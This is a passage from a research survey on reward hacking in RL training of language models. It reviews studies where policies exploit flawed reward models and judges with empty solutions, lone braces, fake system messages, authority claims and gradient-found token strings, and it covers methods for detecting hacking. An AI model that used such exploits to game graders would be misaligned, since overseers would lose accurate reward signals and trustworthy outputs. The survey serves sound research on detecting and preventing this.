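| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6B | 67.5% | 33.9% | 56.9% |

Every model scored below 70% on at least one pattern, and the averages hide some severe failures. GRM-Llama-3.2 picked the better answer in 74.2% of all pairs, but in only 21.4% when the flawed answer's caveats had been removed. The professional patterns have 62 to 70 test pairs each, so a score of 60% has a standard error of about six points. Sampling error that size can't explain a failure as large as GRM's, but it could account for small differences between models.

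The 20B model had a lower average score than two Skywork models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, although it beat each of them on six of the 13 patterns and lost on five. Answers to a slightly different question lowered its average the most, so the ranking depends on how many pairs of each kind the benchmark includes.

Model rankings also depend on the choice of stress test. Across these eight models, the correlation between RewardHackBench and RM-Bench hard scores is only about 0.5, and the best model on RewardHackBench ranks fifth on RM-Bench hard.

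HARVE is a method for repairing the flaws. It finds the directions in which a scalar reward model's internal representation shifts when a flawed answer fools the model, and removes those directions from the weights that turn the representation into a score. This raised accuracy on the targeted patterns by 21.1 points on average, but the gain didn't always extend to other flaws. The 1.8B InternLM2 model's accuracy on the targeted patterns rose from 58.9% to 78.9%, while its RM-Bench hard score stayed at about 59.5%. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy with any of these models, so it is unknown whether RewardHackBench scores predict training outcomes.

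### Process reward models under three kinds of test

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to following flaws from a static test into training. It tests process reward models for mathematics from the Skywork and Qwen families. A solution's overall score is the score of its last step for Skywork and its lowest step score for Qwen.

They first altered solutions, or the questions that went with them, and measured the average change in score on a scale from 0 to 1:

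| Alteration | Qwen, 7B | Skywork, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unsupported assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question replaced by another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models looked robust to style changes, but neither caught every substantive error. The result for replaced questions is unclear because the paper's text says Skywork penalized them heavily and Qwen mostly missed them, while these averages suggest the reverse. Removing the question had little effect, and an earlier study, *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), also found that removing it did little harm to best-of-N results.

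Tiwari and colleagues next used the reward models' gradients to search for token sequences that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. For the 1.5B Skywork model, adding 100 tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same tokens also raised the scores of eight solutions to new problems. The attack was much less effective against the 7B Skywork model. For Qwen, the score was lower after the search, which Tiwari and colleagues interpret as resistance to the attack.

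The final experiment used GRPO to train a 1.5B policy on AIME problems, with either the 1.5B Skywork model or the Qwen model as the only source of reward. With Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to stop after writing one sentence that said it would solve the problem.

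Training mostly exploited weaknesses that the static test had not found. The exploit that worked on Qwen was an empty solution, which none of the alterations produced. The gradient search missed it too, because it could only add text to a flawed solution. Qwen gives a solution the score of its worst step, so added text helps only if it makes that step look better, whereas a policy can leave the step out. Ordinary training quickly found an exploit that the search missed, so the search's failure was poor evidence of robustness.

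Training against Skywork exploited style, which the static test had suggested was harmless. Rephrasing the trained policy's solutions lowered their average score from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy averaged 0.246, so wording accounted for 43% of the gain from training. Model size may explain part of the difference between the two results, since the static test used the 7B Skywork model and the training run used the 1.5B one. The static test also measured the average effect of a rewrite, while training selects the wording that scores best. If rewording changes a score by zero on average with a standard deviation of 0.05, keeping the highest-scoring of 16 versions still raises it by about 0.09 on average.

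The experiment is weaker evidence about how good a policy these reward models could produce. AIME has 30 problems a year, so 4% accuracy means solving about one. A policy this weak might have improved little even with a perfect verifier.

### Attacks that a policy never uses, and attacks nobody tested

A stress test can also reveal flaws that the policy does not exploit during training. The best verifier in Huang and colleagues' experiments accepted more than a quarter of fake explanations, yet they detected no hacking when they trained a policy with it. GRM-Llama-3.2's preference for answers without caveats would likewise do little damage to a policy that almost never omits them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* points out that the risk depends on what the policy writes as well as on the judge, and that accuracy and false-positive rates describe only the judge.

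Adding more attacks to the list doesn't solve this problem, and the list can include only exploits that someone has thought of. A team can easily add empty solutions to its test set after Tiwari and colleagues' result, but the designers of a test made entirely from altered full solutions had no obvious reason to include them before the training run.

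## Which of a judge's errors a policy learns

A policy learns from a judge's mistake only if its own responses trigger the mistake and it can learn to write such responses more or less often. Accuracy counts all mistakes, whether or not they meet these conditions, so two equally accurate judges can train very different policies. To find out which mistakes matter, researchers have planted errors in judges and varied how often policies' responses trigger them.

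### Random and systematic errors

A judge's errors are random if they depend only on whether the answer is correct. They are systematic if they also depend on something in the prompt or response, such as a format or a keyword. *Checking the Checkers* separates the two because a policy can make systematic errors more or less frequent by changing what it writes, but it can't control random errors.

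When a judge's errors are random, a team needs to know little beyond its accuracy. Suppose a judge accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong answers with probability f, so that they earn average rewards of t and f. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which leaves a signal proportional to t − f, and then divides by the standard deviation. Balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct and wrong answers, equals (1 + t − f)/2. Before the division, two judges with the same balanced accuracy therefore give the same average signal, and a judge with 90% balanced accuracy gives 80% of the signal of a perfect one.

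Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) show in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that systematic errors behave differently. They started with an exact checker for sums of decimal numbers and added one kind of error at a time. With the exact checker, their two policies, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, improved from about 20% to 90% correct.

| Error added to the checker | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers, or rejects 50% of correct ones, at random | Learns more slowly, ends at a similar level |
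| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formatting mark | Learns more slowly, ends at a similar level |
| Rejects all answers in English | Learns much more slowly |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the true one | Levels off early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses to almost no correct answers |

Wrong rejections mostly slowed learning, because the policies learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Wrong acceptances did lasting damage. Under the rule that accepted close answers, the checker accepted nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Rewards within a group were then almost all equal, which left the policy little to learn from.

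The two keywords had different effects because of the behavior that came with them. A policy that learned to write "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, but one that learned to write "python" produced code and then made up the code's output. Egashira and colleagues tested many three-token triggers and found that the outcome depended mainly on how often the policy initially used the trigger and whether responses containing it tended to be correct. Triggers that went with wrong answers caused collapse if they were common and tended to fade away if they were rare.

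A lower initial error rate did not guarantee a better policy. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of close answers the checker accepted, so that it accepted only overestimates or only underestimates. If the true sum is 100 and the tolerance is 10%, the original checker accepts anything from 90 to 110, and the stricter one might accept only 100 to 110. The stricter checker makes fewer mistakes but trained worse policies, especially with OLMo. A policy that is unsure of the exact sum does best by aiming for the middle of the accepted range, which is 100 with the original checker and 105 with the stricter one.

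### Predicting the first exploit from exposure

These experiments used invented errors. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (November 2026), Xuanyi Lyu, Yuezhou Zhao and Qing Qin of Columbia University studied flaws that real judges already have. They tested whether a pattern's exposure predicts which flaw a policy exploits first. Exposure combines the judge's false-positive rate with propensity, which is how often the starting policy writes the pattern. Per training step, it gives the number of wrongly rewarded responses to expect:

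exposure per step = responses per step × propensity × false-positive rate

The study covers 14 patterns that replace the answer with text such as a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. Thirteen come from the fake answers that Huang and colleagues used to probe verifiers. A judge's false-positive rate on a pattern is the share of 471 mathematics problems on which the judge accepted a fixed example of that pattern.

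The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step. Lyu and colleagues therefore seeded the patterns before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and together the patterns made up about a quarter. They made three versions of the starting policy and rotated the percentages so that each pattern had each percentage once. A judge's false-positive rate for a pattern stayed the same across the three versions, which separates the effect of the judge from the effect of how often the policy initially writes the pattern.

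The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs of 300 steps, with 256 responses per step and no KL penalty. Four judges each trained all three versions of the policy on hard prompts and again on easy ones, for 24 runs. Three more judges, held out to test the predictions, added nine runs on hard prompts. The other three runs were controls with an unseeded policy. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when the share of test outputs that used it, were wrong and fooled the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row.

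Policies exploited a pattern in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern they exploited had the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. It had the highest false-positive rate in 6 runs and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

Six further runs set the two factors against each other. In each, Lyu and colleagues seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. The policy wrote one of them more often, and the judge accepted the other more often. The table shows one run for each pair:

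| Judge | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure per step | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | first, at step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim to be correct, with a vague explanation | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | no |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim to be correct, with a vague explanation | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | first, at step 60 |
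| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Opening brace | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | first, at step 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | later, at step 50 |

In the first run, the 256 responses in each step contain about 5.5 claims of authority. The judge accepts 61% of them, so they earn about 3.3 rewards per step. The judge accepts vague explanations more often, but each step contains only about 1.5 of them, and they earn about 1.4 rewards. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs.

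Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the first exploit appeared after about 280 steps divided by its exposure per step. Exploitation began somewhat earlier than this in the six two-pattern runs, but always within the margin of error that Lyu and colleagues had recorded in advance. No policy in the main runs learned to exploit a pattern with an exposure below 1.92 per step. That threshold, derived from the first four judges, correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine runs with held-out judges.

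### What accuracy missed

For the first four judges, Lyu and colleagues calculated how well each measure separated exploited patterns from the rest. The AUC was 0.974 for exposure, 0.937 for the false-positive rate, 0.847 for propensity and 0.379 for accuracy. The false-positive rate scores well largely because a policy can't exploit a pattern that the judge never accepts, which makes many of the comparisons easy. Its six misses in 12 runs better show how much it leaves out.

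For a given judge and set of prompts, accuracy is the same for all 14 patterns, so it can't indicate which one a policy will exploit. It can only rank the judges and the two sets of prompts. An AUC below 0.5 means that exploitation was more common where accuracy was higher, but with four judges this is weak evidence that higher accuracy predicts more exploitation. Each judge's overall accuracy, shown in the table below, gives an AUC of about 0.54, close to chance. The lower published AUC must therefore depend on differences in accuracy between the hard and easy prompts.

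| Judge | Balanced accuracy on the policy's answers | Hard-prompt runs with exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.985 | 0 of 3 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 0.979 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.967 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.933 | 1 of 3 |

The two most accurate judges, xVerify and R1-Distill-Verifier, differ by 0.6 percentage points in accuracy, yet policies exploited R1-Distill-Verifier in every run on hard prompts and never exploited xVerify. xVerify accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, while R1-Distill-Verifier accepted a lone opening brace on 63%. Ordinary answers rarely consist of a lone brace, so an accuracy test built from them can't detect this difference.

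In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the fine-tuned R1-Distill-Verifier failed, while the DeepSeek model, the less accurate base model, did not. The new runs repeat that comparison with identical starting policies, so within each pair only the judge differs. The fine-tuned verifier accepted the opening brace on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the base model accepted them on 13% and 37%. As a result, the base model's highest exposure passed 1.92 with only one of the three starting policies, the one that later exploited it. Low exposure may also explain why Huang and colleagues' policy did not exploit the base model. The repeat doesn't show that fine-tuning caused the weakness, because the two judges still had different prompts.

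### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Exploitation happened only on hard prompts, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and not on easy prompts, which it had solved five to seven times. Early in training, the judges accepted 14.7% of the fake answers in each set, so no measure of their errors on these patterns could have predicted the difference.

GRPO's advantage formula offers an explanation. Suppose the judge accepts a fraction q of the eight responses in a group, giving each of these a reward of 1 and the others 0. The mean reward is q, and the sample standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7). An accepted response therefore has an advantage of:

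(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

Early in training, the judges that policies later exploited accepted about 21% of responses on hard prompts and 64% on easy ones. The formula gives an accepted response an advantage of 1.8 on the hard prompts and 0.7 on the easy ones. An accepted fake answer therefore received about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard prompt, where few correct answers competed with it.

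The judge also rejects some of the fake answers, and each rejection counts against the pattern. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability f, the pattern's average advantage is:

√(7/8) × (f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

A pattern spreads only if the judge's acceptance rate for it (f) is higher than its acceptance rate for the policy's responses in general (q). A flaw with f = 0.61 has an average advantage of about +0.92 when q = 0.21 and −0.06 when q = 0.64, so it would spread on hard prompts and slowly fade on easy ones. Multiplying propensity by this average advantage raised the AUC from 0.974 to 0.993.

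Difficulty may not be the only cause, because the hard and easy prompts came from different mixtures of two datasets. The acceptance rates differed in the same way within one of the datasets, but Lyu and colleagues did not train policies on prompts from only one dataset.

The same formula explains why exposure predicts only the first exploit. As more responses in the group use that exploit, q approaches the judge's acceptance rate for it. A second pattern can then gain only if the judge accepts it even more often and the policy still writes it. In all six runs where a policy later exploited a second pattern, the judge had a higher false-positive rate for that pattern than for the first. In the run where the policy first exploited the opening brace, "Thought process:" had replaced it by step 300. A policy can therefore end up exploiting the judge's worst flaw even if that flaw starts with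 low exposure.

Fixing one flaw at a time did not help much. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of the runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. When the rule blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited, the policy exploited another one only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original run.

### Errors without seeding

None of the three control runs with an unseeded policy led to exploitation, even with the judge that was easiest to fool. The experiment therefore shows which flaw a policy learns to exploit when it already produces several, but not how often policies discover such flaws on their own. It used a single small policy, problems with whole-number answers and a list of known patterns, and the 12 main runs with exploitation came from only three starting policies. A larger policy, or one trained for longer, might find an unlisted pattern, for which exposure can't be calculated.

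The list also leaves out ordinary wrong answers. The pattern detectors ignored any response that contained real mathematical work, yet fluent solutions with a mistake fooled the judges in Wang's experiments without any seeding. A policy often writes such answers from the first step of training.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured natural errors of this kind in programming. MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them all. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks with these tests as the reward, and again with a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Like exposure, this count depends on both how often the policy writes wrong programs and how often the tests accept them.

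The count predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs during training, with a Spearman correlation of 0.80. But the share of wrongly rewarded programs was at its long-run level from the first steps and did not grow over 400 steps, so the correlation mainly shows that samples taken before training resemble those taken during it. Training with the weaker tests also did little harm, as the resulting policies scored only 0.2 percentage points lower on new tasks than those trained with the larger set. A gap above 0.75 points is unlikely, according to Zhang's analysis. About half of the programs counted as wrongly rewarded had real bugs, and the rest failed the larger set for other reasons.

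The errors in Zhang's experiment did not spread, possibly because a wrong program that passes the tests for one task is useless on any other. By contrast, a weak judge can wrongly accept a single brace as the answer to every problem.

### Errors about one question and errors about a kind of question

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (November 2026) directly tests which of a grader's errors a policy learns. Liang Yue and Eric Vance, of the University of Colorado Boulder, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 814 GRPO runs to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering therefore had the higher expected reward only if the grader was more than 50% likely to accept the answer. Yue and Vance trained each policy on 750 questions and tested it on about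 750 others.

Policies exploited scattered errors on the training questions but hardly at all on new ones. One artificial grader accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen so that no policy could predict them. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the policies' wrong answers to the training questions, which shows that they had memorized the answers that earned a reward. On new questions it accepted 35% to 36%, the rate expected by chance. Results with real judges were similar. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained against it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points.

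Errors about one kind of question spread to new questions of that kind. The judges often rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, because Yue and Vance had made them strict. At the usual threshold, the judges accepted so many wrong answers that the policies never learned to say "I don't know". At the strictest setting, which accepted only answers rated above 98%, one judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic despite giving it a 96% probability of being correct.

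Llama knew the answers to 12 of the training questions about such capitals, and this judge rejected its answers to 11 of them. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former capitals that it had known and that were not in the training set. It still answered almost every question about the capital of a present-day country.

To confirm that these few verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed copy of its rejections and changed only the verdicts on the 12 questions. They did this at a more lenient setting, where the judge had accepted as many answers as the answer key. The results are averages over three Llama runs with each version:

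| Outcome on new questions | All 12 answers accepted | All 12 answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Known capitals of former states refused | 5% | 90% |
| All questions answered "I don't know" | 8% | 6% |
| Reward according to the answer key, out of 100 | 74.1 | 71.4 |

The 12 verdicts are 1.6% of the 750 training questions, so an accuracy test would barely distinguish the two versions. The usual checks after training would not reveal the loss either. The policy that had lost the category answered "I don't know" slightly less often overall, and its reward was only 2.7 points lower, a difference that might be mistaken for normal variation between runs.

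When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama policies trained with the strict judges correctly answered 95% of the questions about former capitals that they had refused, so training had not erased their knowledge of the capitals.

Combining five judges by majority vote did not remove the error, because the judges rejected the same answers. The vote separated right from wrong answers better than any single judge, with an AUC of 0.96 on Qwen's answers and 0.90 on Llama's. At the strictest setting, it still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers. The resulting policies refused questions about 85% of the former capitals that Qwen could name before training and 95% of those that Llama could.

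The policies inherited the judge's error rather than hacking the reward. They generalized the error into a rule and applied it more strictly than the judge did. At the strictest setting, Llama refused to give 62% to 95% of the former capitals that its judge would have accepted. Each refusal earned half the reward of an accepted answer, so the rule lowered the policy's reward on those questions. Exposure would not predict this problem either, because it counts only wrong acceptances.

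Wrong rejections did lasting harm to Yue and Vance's policies but only slowed learning in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. The difference probably comes from what each policy was rewarded for doing to avoid a rejected answer. In the arithmetic experiments, a policy that could rewrite a correct sum in another format or language kept its ability to add, whereas Yue and Vance's policies could safely give no answer.

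Scattered wrong rejections were harmful too when they were frequent enough. On NQ-open, another set of factual questions, the answer key itself rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers because their wording differed from the reference. Four of six Qwen runs trained with that key produced policies that answered "I don't know" to every question.

Yue and Vance found the problem with former capitals by looking at the judges' rejections, then tested for it on a list of their own. To check that it wasn't a special case, they looked at questions asking which country a place is in, another type the strict judges often rejected. On 2,569 fresh questions, Llama policies trained with these judges refused 83% of the country questions that the original model had answered correctly and consistently, compared with 42% for policies trained with equally strict but random rejections. All these runs used short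 factual answers and a KL penalty. On open-ended requests, the judges' rejections did not cluster by category, so the researchers could not test whether the effect extends to such tasks.

### A blind test of early predictors

Wang looked for a measure that could predict, before training, how deeply a policy would hack its judge. The study compared eight candidate measures with AUC and two other baselines on eight of the policy-judge pairings described earlier. The calibration slope, which measures how quickly the chance that an answer is correct rises with the judge's score, performed best. Its rank correlation with the eventual depth of hacking was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC.

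That correlation was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the eight pairings came from only four judges, each used with two policies, and a judge's slope was similar for both. If eight unrelated measures each ranked four judges at random, there would be a 29% chance that at least one put them in exactly the right order. Wang also notes that the slope mostly reflects how widely a judge's scores are spread, which may be unrelated to how easy the judge is to fool.

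Wang then fixed the choice of predictor and its fitted formula before training a policy against three new judges. The slope put two of the three pairs of judges in the right order, while AUC got all three right. AUC also predicted the depth of hacking more accurately, with an average error of 0.095 compared with 0.188 for the slope. The pair the slope got wrong was OLMo-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which come from different model families. OLMo's scores were more widely spread, which should have made it safer, but the policy fooled it more. The test is inconclusive because a random ranking would put three judges in the right order one time in six.

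## Evaluations designed to account for optimization

A fixed test set can't show what the policy will write or how training will change it. Researchers have tried to address this with redesigned benchmarks, measurements taken during training, and experiments with judges whose flaws are known. These methods differ in whether they use the policy's own responses, whether they need a gold measure, how many resources they require, and whether anyone has checked them against training runs that weren't used to design them.

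### Benchmarks fitted to measured overoptimization

Kim and colleagues propose designing benchmarks whose scores track what they call the degree of overoptimization, γ. As in their comparison of reward models on mathematics problems, γ is the area between the gold and proxy curves for best-of-N sampling, divided by the area under the gold curve.

The paper's main text describes the proxy curve as the reward model's own score, but the appendix plots the gold reward of the solutions each reward model picks, and the published values fit that reading better. On this reading, the gold curve is the gain from picking solutions with the gold measure, and the proxy curve is the gain from picking them with the reward model. If the average gain over the range is 50 points with the gold measure and 20 with the reward model, γ is 0.6. A reward model whose picks are no better than random has a γ of about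 1.

So γ mainly measures how much of the available improvement a reward model misses. A slow, steady gain can produce the same γ as an early gain followed by a fall, although only the second is overoptimization as usually defined. In the published tables for MetaMath-Mistral-7B, the correlation between γ and best-of-64 accuracy on the same problems is −0.995 across 14 reward models, so they are practically the same measurement. PPO is a more independent test, and γ explains about 75% of the variation in accuracy among ten PPO policies trained from the Mistral model and about 82% among nine trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

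Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 scores per reward model, while a benchmark with six solutions per problem takes about 3,000. Kim and colleagues therefore compared 16 benchmark designs to see which ones tracked γ best. They draw three rules from the results, which are given here for the Mistral policy:

- Correct and wrong answers should differ in little except correctness. Rewriting only RewardBench's human solutions raised the share of the variation in γ that accuracy explained from 3% to 18%, and replacing only the wrong solutions raised it to 25%. Doing both raised it to 82%.
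- Each prompt should have several comparisons. Most of the benefit came from using three wrong solutions instead of one, and nine added little more. Wen and colleagues also found that more responses per prompt usually helped.
- Answers should come from many models. When one model wrote all the wrong solutions, accuracy explained between 50% and 75% of the variation in γ, depending on the model. Two different random mixtures of models both gave 82%.

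Kim and colleagues also warn against relying too heavily on γ when designing a benchmark. The design that best predicted γ used three correct and three wrong solutions per problem, and gave credit only if every correct solution outscored every wrong one. It explained 94% of the variation in γ but 74% of the variation in PPO results. Averaging accuracy over the nine pairs of correct and wrong solutions explained less of the variation in γ (89%) but more of the variation in PPO results (83%).

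This is likely because γ is measured with best-of-N, where only the top-scoring response matters. PPO learns from score differences among all the responses, including poor ones, so partial credit for a mostly correct ranking is informative. A benchmark for PPO may also need to test the size of those differences, as the Ties score in RewardBench 2 does.

The warning is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. That evidence depends on ten PPO policies with similar accuracies, and with the Llama policy the same two designs explain about 79% and 82% of the PPO results.

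The rules also have not been independently tested in reinforcement learning, because Kim and colleagues used the same PPO runs to compare the designs. They did test the averaged design on code and safety with nine reward models, using best-of-16, and it predicted the results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did in both areas. In safety, its rank correlation with the results was above 0.6, but the linear relationship was not significant. RM-Bench's scores had a strong negative correlation with the safety results.

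### The self-internalization gap

A benchmark built on these rules still uses fixed responses, mostly from other models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues instead take a measurement from the policy as it trains, and it needs no gold measure. During training, the policy never sees the rubric. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten responses to each of 300 test prompts. They then calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to these responses with and without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is:

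Δ = average of [log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it]

If the two values are −0.9 and −0.6, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 26% less probable without the rubric. The gap is negative on average because −Δ estimates a KL divergence per token. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's ordinary responses become more like those it generates when given the rubric.

Those rubric-guided responses are a good target, at least by the rubric's own standard. With the rubric in its prompt, even the untrained policy scored 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science with the panel of stronger judges, higher than any trained policy scored without the rubric. The scores of the rubric-guided responses also stayed nearly constant in the two runs with the weak judge, so changes in the gap came mainly from the policy's responses without the rubric.

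Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so it was not useful for deciding when to stop training. The gap peaked at the same step as the panel's reward with a 14-billion-parameter policy and 75 steps before it with a 32-billion-parameter policy.

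The correlations overstate how well the method works, because any two quantities that rise for most of a run will be strongly correlated. The timing of the peaks is better evidence, but every measure peaked near the end with the strong judge, so only the four runs with the weak judge can provide this evidence, and each used a single random seed. Stopping at the right time also made little difference to the panel's reward. Across the three policy sizes in medicine, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13%, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's peak.

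The gap also can't detect faults in the rubric, because its definition assumes rubric-guided responses are ideal. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end, even though the panel preferred the untrained policy when judging without the rubric. Measuring the gap also requires a training run, so it can help a team decide when to stop training but can't help them choose a judge beforehand.

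*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) looks for signs of overoptimization in the policy's hidden states, its internal representations of a response. Eight overoptimized responses produced clearly different hidden states from eight normal ones. This is weak evidence for a general detector. In the paper's case study, the reward model had learned to favour apologies, and a response full of apologies would produce different hidden states from a normal answer whether or not it earned a high reward.

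### Judges kept outside the training loop

A more direct approach is to have a stronger judge grade the policy throughout training without using its grades as the reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 policies on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the policy answered questions from a different benchmark in the same field, and both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers.

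In the 8-billion-parameter medical run, Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. In the science run, Sonnet's score fell by about 22 points between its peak and step 600.

Yang and colleagues treat this divergence as the sign of hacking and ignore the size of the gap between the judges. A judge that is always more lenient by the same amount has a higher curve, but this can't make one curve fall while the other rises. The reasoning fails if the stronger judge's errors change as the policy changes, which happened when Liu and colleagues' policy learned to fool its gold judge. Late in the science run, every response reached the length limit, so cut-off answers may explain part of the fall.

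The outside judge revealed differences that other measures missed. Yang and colleagues tested a method that leaves a random share of each rubric's criteria out of the reward at every step, so that the policy can't rely on any one criterion. They compared it with ordinary training:

| Field, 8B policy | Criteria left out | Training reward, steps 400–600 | Best score from Sonnet | Sonnet's score, steps 400–600 |
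|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | none | 98.0 | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | about 50% | 97.6 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | none | 94.8 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | about 50% | 95.7 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

In science, the best scores differ by 2.3 points and the later scores by 7.0. Keeping only the best checkpoint, as Malik and colleagues did, would have hidden most of the benefit. Each row comes from a single run, but the smaller policies mostly showed the same pattern.

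Yang and colleagues did not train with Sonnet because it costs 20 times as much per input token as GPT-4o-mini. Using Sonnet to grade 368 science answers every 20 steps averages about 18 gradings a step, which cost about as much as 370 GPT-4o-mini gradings. Checking less often would cost less but might miss the peak.

### Judges with planted biases

With a real judge, researchers don't know in advance which flaw a policy will exploit or exactly when it starts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL in which they do. The reward has two parts:

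reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the response and 0 otherwise. The features are certain words, a friendly tone, self-praise and a fixed format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, with one feature per run. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the bonus made up a noticeable part of the reward and the feature was common among high-scoring responses.

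Six of the eight runs led to hacking:

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

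The odds ratio compares how often the feature appears in good and poor responses, as graded by the ordinary judge. A value of 0.53 means the odds of finding self-praise in a good response were about half those in a poor one. Hacking tended to start later when the ratio was low. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces whatever accompanies good answers, so the policy soon produces more of a feature with a high ratio and earns the bonus for it more often. In their account, the pressure towards quality works against a feature that accompanies poor answers.

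The rank correlation between odds ratio and the step at which hacking starts is about −0.83, but across only six runs. The two latest starts both involve self-praise, so some other property of self-praise could explain why they were late. The two runs without hacking rewarded a friendly tone on VerInstruct and a fixed format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues think these features were too rare for the policy to discover in time, which fits the idea that exposure depends on propensity.

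Once hacking began, its speed depended on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the required format 66% of the time and each of the other features at least 95% of the time. In the format run, the share of high-scoring responses with that format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0 points.

Besides adding unwanted phrases, training with the self-praise bonus lowered the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

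CHERRL is useful for testing explanations of hacking and methods for detecting it. It can't rank real judges, whose flaws are unknown and probably less consistent than a planted bonus. Wang and colleagues also don't relate hacking to the judges' benchmark accuracy.

They also used CHERRL to test an AI agent that reads training logs and estimates when hacking began, without access to the two parts of the reward. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average and cost about five cents per run. Two simpler monitors, which read a fixed sample of responses, each missed three of the six cases. But the agent read each log after training had finished, and all six logs contained hacking. The test therefore doesn't show whether the agent could give an early warning or how often it would raise a false alarm.

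### Short pilot runs and best-of-N curves

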